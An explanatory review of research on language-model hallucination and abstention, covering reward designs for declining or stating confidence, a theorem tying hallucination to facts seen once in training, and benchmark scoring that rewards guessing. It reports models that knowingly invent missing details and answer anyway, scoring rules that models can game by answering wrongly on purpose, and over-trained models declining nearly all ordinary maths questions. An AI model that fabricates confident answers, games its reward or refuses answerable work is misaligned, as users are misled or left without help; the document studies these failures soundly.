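Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on long, human-written answers from seven fields and asked them for 500 biographies. GPT-4o judged how informative each biography was compared with one from a LIMA-trained model, and was told to ignore whether they were true. The informativeness score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. The scores for UNIT-ref exclude the reflection.

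| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B: true claims | Llama-3.1-8B: informativeness | Qwen2.5-14B: true claims | Qwen2.5-14B: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 50.2% | 15.6 | 49.6% | 47.5 |
| UNIT-cut | 70.5% | 10.0 | 54.4% | 39.7 |
| UNIT-ref | 49.8% | 15.8 | 44.9% | 36.0 |

UNIT-cut made answers more accurate with every mixture of training data tested. It made Llama's answers less informative every time, but often made Qwen's more informative. UNIT-ref had no significant overall effect on accuracy or informativeness, despite Qwen's large losses in this table.

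The reflections did little to help find errors. Wu and colleagues scored the models by averaging the share of false claims they flagged and the share of true claims they left unflagged. Flagging at random scores 50 percent, and the models mostly scored between 50 and 55. They were better at predicting which claims the uncertainty measure would pick out, scoring between 57 and 72 percent. The main weakness is the measure itself, which rarely scored above 65 percent at separating false claims from true ones, even with the best possible cut-off. A reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss many of the errors.

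### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to abstention

Other studies support Shi and colleagues' finding that ordinary RL can remove most refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer outright, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user has not stated. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often on average than the chat models they came from, but they had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence about RL. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each step of fine-tuning. Its RL step made it worse at abstaining.

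Models sometimes detect that a question cannot be answered but answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

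Shi and colleagues restored refusals by replacing 10 percent of the mathematics problems in RL with unanswerable versions, made for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarding only "I don't know" as the response to them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model refused 9 percent of unanswerable factual questions after ordinary RL and 99 percent after RL with the new mixture. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90 to 85 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely learned to decline unanswerable mathematics problems. The 99 percent is hard to interpret because all the answerable test questions were mathematics, so the model may have learned to refuse factual questions in general.

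### Rewarding abstention

A reward can also treat abstention as a separate outcome. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If R of the n answers sampled for a question are right and W are wrong, the mean reward is (R − W) / n. An abstention's reward of 0 is above this mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and training then makes abstention more likely.

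They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives its closed-book results.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| RL with +1 for right, −1 for anything else | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| RL with +1, 0 and −1 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

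The two RL rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. Changing it from −1 to 0 avoided about ten errors for each correct answer lost, a much better ratio than in the R-Tuning example. When the models could also read retrieved documents, training with the three-part reward cut errors from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and raised correct answers from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining reduced errors further, to 15.8 percent, but correct answers fell to about 50 percent.

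### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, which lets each user or product decide how much doubt to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this behaviour by subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

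R = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some scoring rules lack this property. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0, so the model could raise its score by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards do lead to such gaming,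 and that accuracy suffers most on the harder questions.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
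|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. But an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, so a confidence threshold that works on the training subject may be badly wrong elsewhere. After ordinary RL, the model was worse calibrated on the other sets than the base model, though it never had to state its confidence during that training.

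A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Refusals that follow the wrong signal

A model trained to abstain can start declining questions in subjects where it does not need to. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original chat model solved 83 percent of them. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3 percent and solved 2.4 percent. Ordinary SFT on the same factual questions also cut the share solved, to 16.3 percent, so fine-tuning did harm beyond causing refusals. The model trained with the three-part reward declined 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent.

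Whether a model declines to answer can depend more on the form of the question than on whether the model knows the answer. When a question names the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", a model can always produce something plausible by picking one. The R-Tuning model declined only 5.8 percent of such questions and got 43.7 percent wrong, although it declined about a third of closed-book CRAG questions overall. The three-part reward reduced the errors to 16.5 percent, mostly because the model answered more of these questions correctly.

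Labels can also become outdated during training. Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. They then tried giving +1 for abstaining on those questions. With retrieved documents, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They think that because the labels were fixed, training kept rewarding the model for declining questions it had become able to answer, but they did not test this by updating the labels. The simpler reward avoids the problem because it compares answers from the current model.

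A test with only unanswerable questions cannot show whether a model refuses too often. Zhang and colleagues reported that their R-Tuning models refused between 87 and 99 percent of the questions in three such sets, including the unanswerable part of SelfAware. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* applied R-Tuning to a different model and tested it on both parts of SelfAware, the model flagged 78 percent of the unanswerable questions and 87 percent of the answerable ones.

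## Scoring answers so that guessing does not pay

A model that has learned to abstain can drop in the rankings, because most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why even the strongest models still hallucinate. When they asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

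They argue mathematically that pretraining leads a base model to make some false statements even if its training text contains none. They also argue that scoring tests only by the number of right answers then gives developers a reason to keep the model guessing.

### From judging statements to writing them

The mathematical part compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It calculates the probability of each statement and accepts those above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If m is the share of items it misjudges, then

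err ≥ 2m − |V| / |E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- **|V| / |E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the cut-off and how often texts from the training source do.

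The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each error counts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts an error only if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Valid statements that the model rejects also imply errors. A calibrated model puts as much probability below the cut-off as the training source does, and the few valid texts there can account for only a little of it, so the rest must fall on errors.

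Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A base model that always names a date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error, including the right one. It misclassifies both valid replies and none of the errors, so m is 0.5. Since no text exceeds the cut-off, δ is 0. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

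Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. For the same reason, pretraining tends to make the rate at which a base model's answers agree with each other match its accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues replace m with something that a developer could in principle count. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

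err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If eight of ten birthday statements are about Einstein and the other two are about two different people, sr is 20 percent, because it counts statements, even though two of the three people appear only once.

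Singletons indicate how much the text leaves out. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five future sightings should be of a new species. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the proof by Kalai and colleagues extends it to text that includes abstentions. Training provides no information about the missing facts, so the proof can treat each right answer as a random draw made after training. The model then misjudges half of these items on average, whatever its cut-off.

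If sr is 20 percent for birthdays, a calibrated base model should get about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million examples, the correction terms reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate to 18 percent. With only a million, it falls to about 8 percent, so the formula is of little use for small collections. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every fact in the text and guesses evenly about the rest. It errs on only about 20 percent of the questions, and a calibrated model could hardly do better.

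The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has one right answer, written in one way.
- The answers are random and unrelated to each other.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. The error rate should also be higher if users ask mostly about obscure people. It could be lower for facts a model can partly infer, such as a painter's country of birth from the painter's name. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

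Invented citations don't fit the formula so well. Published articles usually appear in many places, such as their authors' web pages and other articles' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet chat models are known for citing articles that do not exist. This does not contradict the bound, which is only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such details much less reliably than a database of titles would.

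### Why a chat model can avoid these errors

The theorem is consistent with a model that never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything. If the training text rarely contains "I don't know", such a model has a δ of almost 1, so the right-hand side of the formula is negative and the model can have an error rate of zero. Santosh Vempala himself raised this case as an objection to the theorem when he presented the work of Kalai and colleagues.

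The theorem therefore rules out a base model that is both calibrated and free of such errors, but a chat model doesn't have to stay calibrated in this sense. Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because a calibrated model would produce that answer only as often as it appears in the text and keep guessing the rest of the time.

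Calibration here concerns the probability that the model writes each text. A chat model that loses this calibration can still convey its confidence accurately, for instance by abstaining whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. Vempala calls this "behavioral calibration".

### Choosing a penalty

Right-or-wrong grading creates the same incentive to guess as the usual reward in reinforcement learning, because a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Even guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so they can end up favouring models that guess even if nobody trains on the tests.

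Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it may still score an invented answer higher than an admission of uncertainty. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But a model that got every question wrong and stated 0 percent confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

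Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, as it does in training. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t = L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent with a penalty of 1, 75 percent with a penalty of 3 and 90 percent with a penalty of 9. A tester can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

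No single penalty suits every use, because an invented acronym usually does little harm, whereas overstating how many people a lift can carry is dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", stating the scoring rule in the question. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams with different marking schemes. Penalties are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that a language model can read the rule, and they want the main tests to state it. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but they think these have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

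### The experiment with SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A language model marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put these questions to four leading models, with and without a simple filter:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
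3. If they agree, the first answer stands. Otherwise the model abstains.

The table shows the results for prompts that did not mention scoring, as percentages of all questions. Each error figure is the difference between two rounded scores, so it may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, no filter | Right, with filter | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
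| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The filter prevented two to four errors for each right answer it lost. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank every model lower with the filter than without it.

The next table shows the scores with a penalty of 1, which are the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In the last two columns, the prompt included the scoring rule.

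| Model | Rule not stated, no filter | Rule not stated, with filter | Rule stated, no filter | Rule stated, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The penalty alone makes the filter worthwhile, whether or not the model knows about the penalty. Telling the model the rule also raised the unfiltered scores by 3 to 20 points. For Grok 4, this helped about as much as the filter did.

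Kalai and colleagues also report that the method with two answers improved accuracy by 1 or 2 points when the stated penalty was zero. Because the rule then told the models never to abstain, the researchers replaced the filter with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gain therefore shows that two attempts are better than one. It is weaker support for their proposal than it appears, because it doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

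With penalties of 3 and 9, the models abstained more often, but without the filter all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. Mohamadi and colleagues found that commercial models hardly abstain even under a stated penalty of 100 points, which also suggests that current models do not adjust enough when they are only told the rule.

Stating the rule can also separate what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. Kalai and colleagues compared two smaller OpenAI models this way.

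| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini appears to know more than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead when both models had reason to guess. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its share of right answers rose by less than 6 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. If a wrong answer loses more than about a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini scores better on average by abstaining from those questions.

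### Objections to the incentive account

Users rarely say how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions are therefore more realistic tests than questions that state a scoring rule. A model that avoids guessing when the question states a penalty for errors may go back to guessing when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues also classify answers only as right, wrong or abstaining, which leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", often the most useful kind.

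A larger gap is that the experiment compared scoring rules without changing how anyone trains or selects a model. It shows that accuracy tests favour the unfiltered version, but not that developers respond to this incentive or that their models hallucinate more as a result. Those are plausible inferences, since the experiments that varied rewards in reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off in small models.

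Kalai and colleagues argue that more accurate models will not solve the problem without new scoring, because some questions have no available answer.

Better scoring does less to reduce errors that a model makes with confidence. Hu and colleagues, who found that models can choose the wrong scientist despite knowing the decisive fact, also wrote 500 questions about everyday situations. In one, the user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates across the 500 questions were 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 percent for GPT, 16.2 percent for Claude and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek.

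Under a penalty of 9, a model that is 95 percent sure of a wrong answer should still give it, and the two-answer filter will miss the error if the model repeats it. The general theorem covers such mistakes because it applies to any failure to tell valid statements from invalid ones. The singleton rate can't predict them, though, since the relevant facts may appear many times in the training text.

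### Current models and three different rates

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall that does penalize errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). When the company revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

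The ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page uses three measures:

- **Accuracy** is right answers divided by all questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is wrong answers divided by all replies that are not right, which include partly right answers and abstentions.
- **Net score** subtracts wrong answers from right ones, per 100 questions. Abstaining counts as 0, so answering pays above 50 percent confidence.

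Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. The table compares it with two models that led on accuracy before the October revision. The wrong-answer figures and hallucination rates are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores, so rounding may shift the rates by a few points.

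| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of replies that are not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis. Scores have risen quickly since the test appeared in November 2025. At that time, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

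Fable 5.2's error rate looks low or high depending on the denominator. It answers about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly, which is about 13 percent of its definite answers. But it leaves only about 9 questions unanswered or partly answered, so wrong answers make up more than half of the 21 it does not get right. This share is called the hallucination rate, and it is similar for OpenAI's newest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second only to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, and at 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

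A model can have the highest accuracy and still answer wrongly, rather than decline, on most of the questions it doesn't get right. Accuracy depends mainly on how many facts the model can recall, while the hallucination rate depends on how often it gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions instead of declining. More knowledge can even raise the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40 percent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67 percent, although it makes no new errors.

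Not all of these errors are blind guesses. Suppose another model is certain of 70 answers, all of them right, and 60 percent sure of the other 30. If it answers everything, it should get 18 of those 30 right and 12 wrong, which raises its net score from 70 to 76. Answering is therefore the better choice, yet the model's hallucination rate is 100 percent, because the rate leaves out the 18 guesses that were right.

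At the other extreme, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4 percent, the lowest in the current ranking. Argon's low rate seems to come with fewer right answers. The best net score in October was 48, so Argon's was no higher, and because it made so few errors, it got no more than about half the questions right.

Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B is third in the current ranking with 8 percent, and MiniCPM5-1B once led with 1 percent. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to identify which questions it can't answer. A model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that can read a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

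Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model with 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones, roughly the best that Argon's figures allow, scores far below Fable 5.2 when the penalty is 0 or 1 point. With a penalty of 3, it scores 50 − 6 = 44, and Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 36 = 43. Fable 5.2 might do better if the prompt stated the penalty, because it could decline to give its less certain answers.

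At least one prominent overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now penalizes guessing. Its current version gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5 percent. If non-hallucination means 100 percent minus the hallucination rate, then a model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions gains from replacing an abstention with a guess only if the guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. Artificial Analysis also has a newer index that uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. Most of the Intelligence Index still consists of tasks such as coding and scientific research, where reporting failure usually scores no better than submitting a wrong result.
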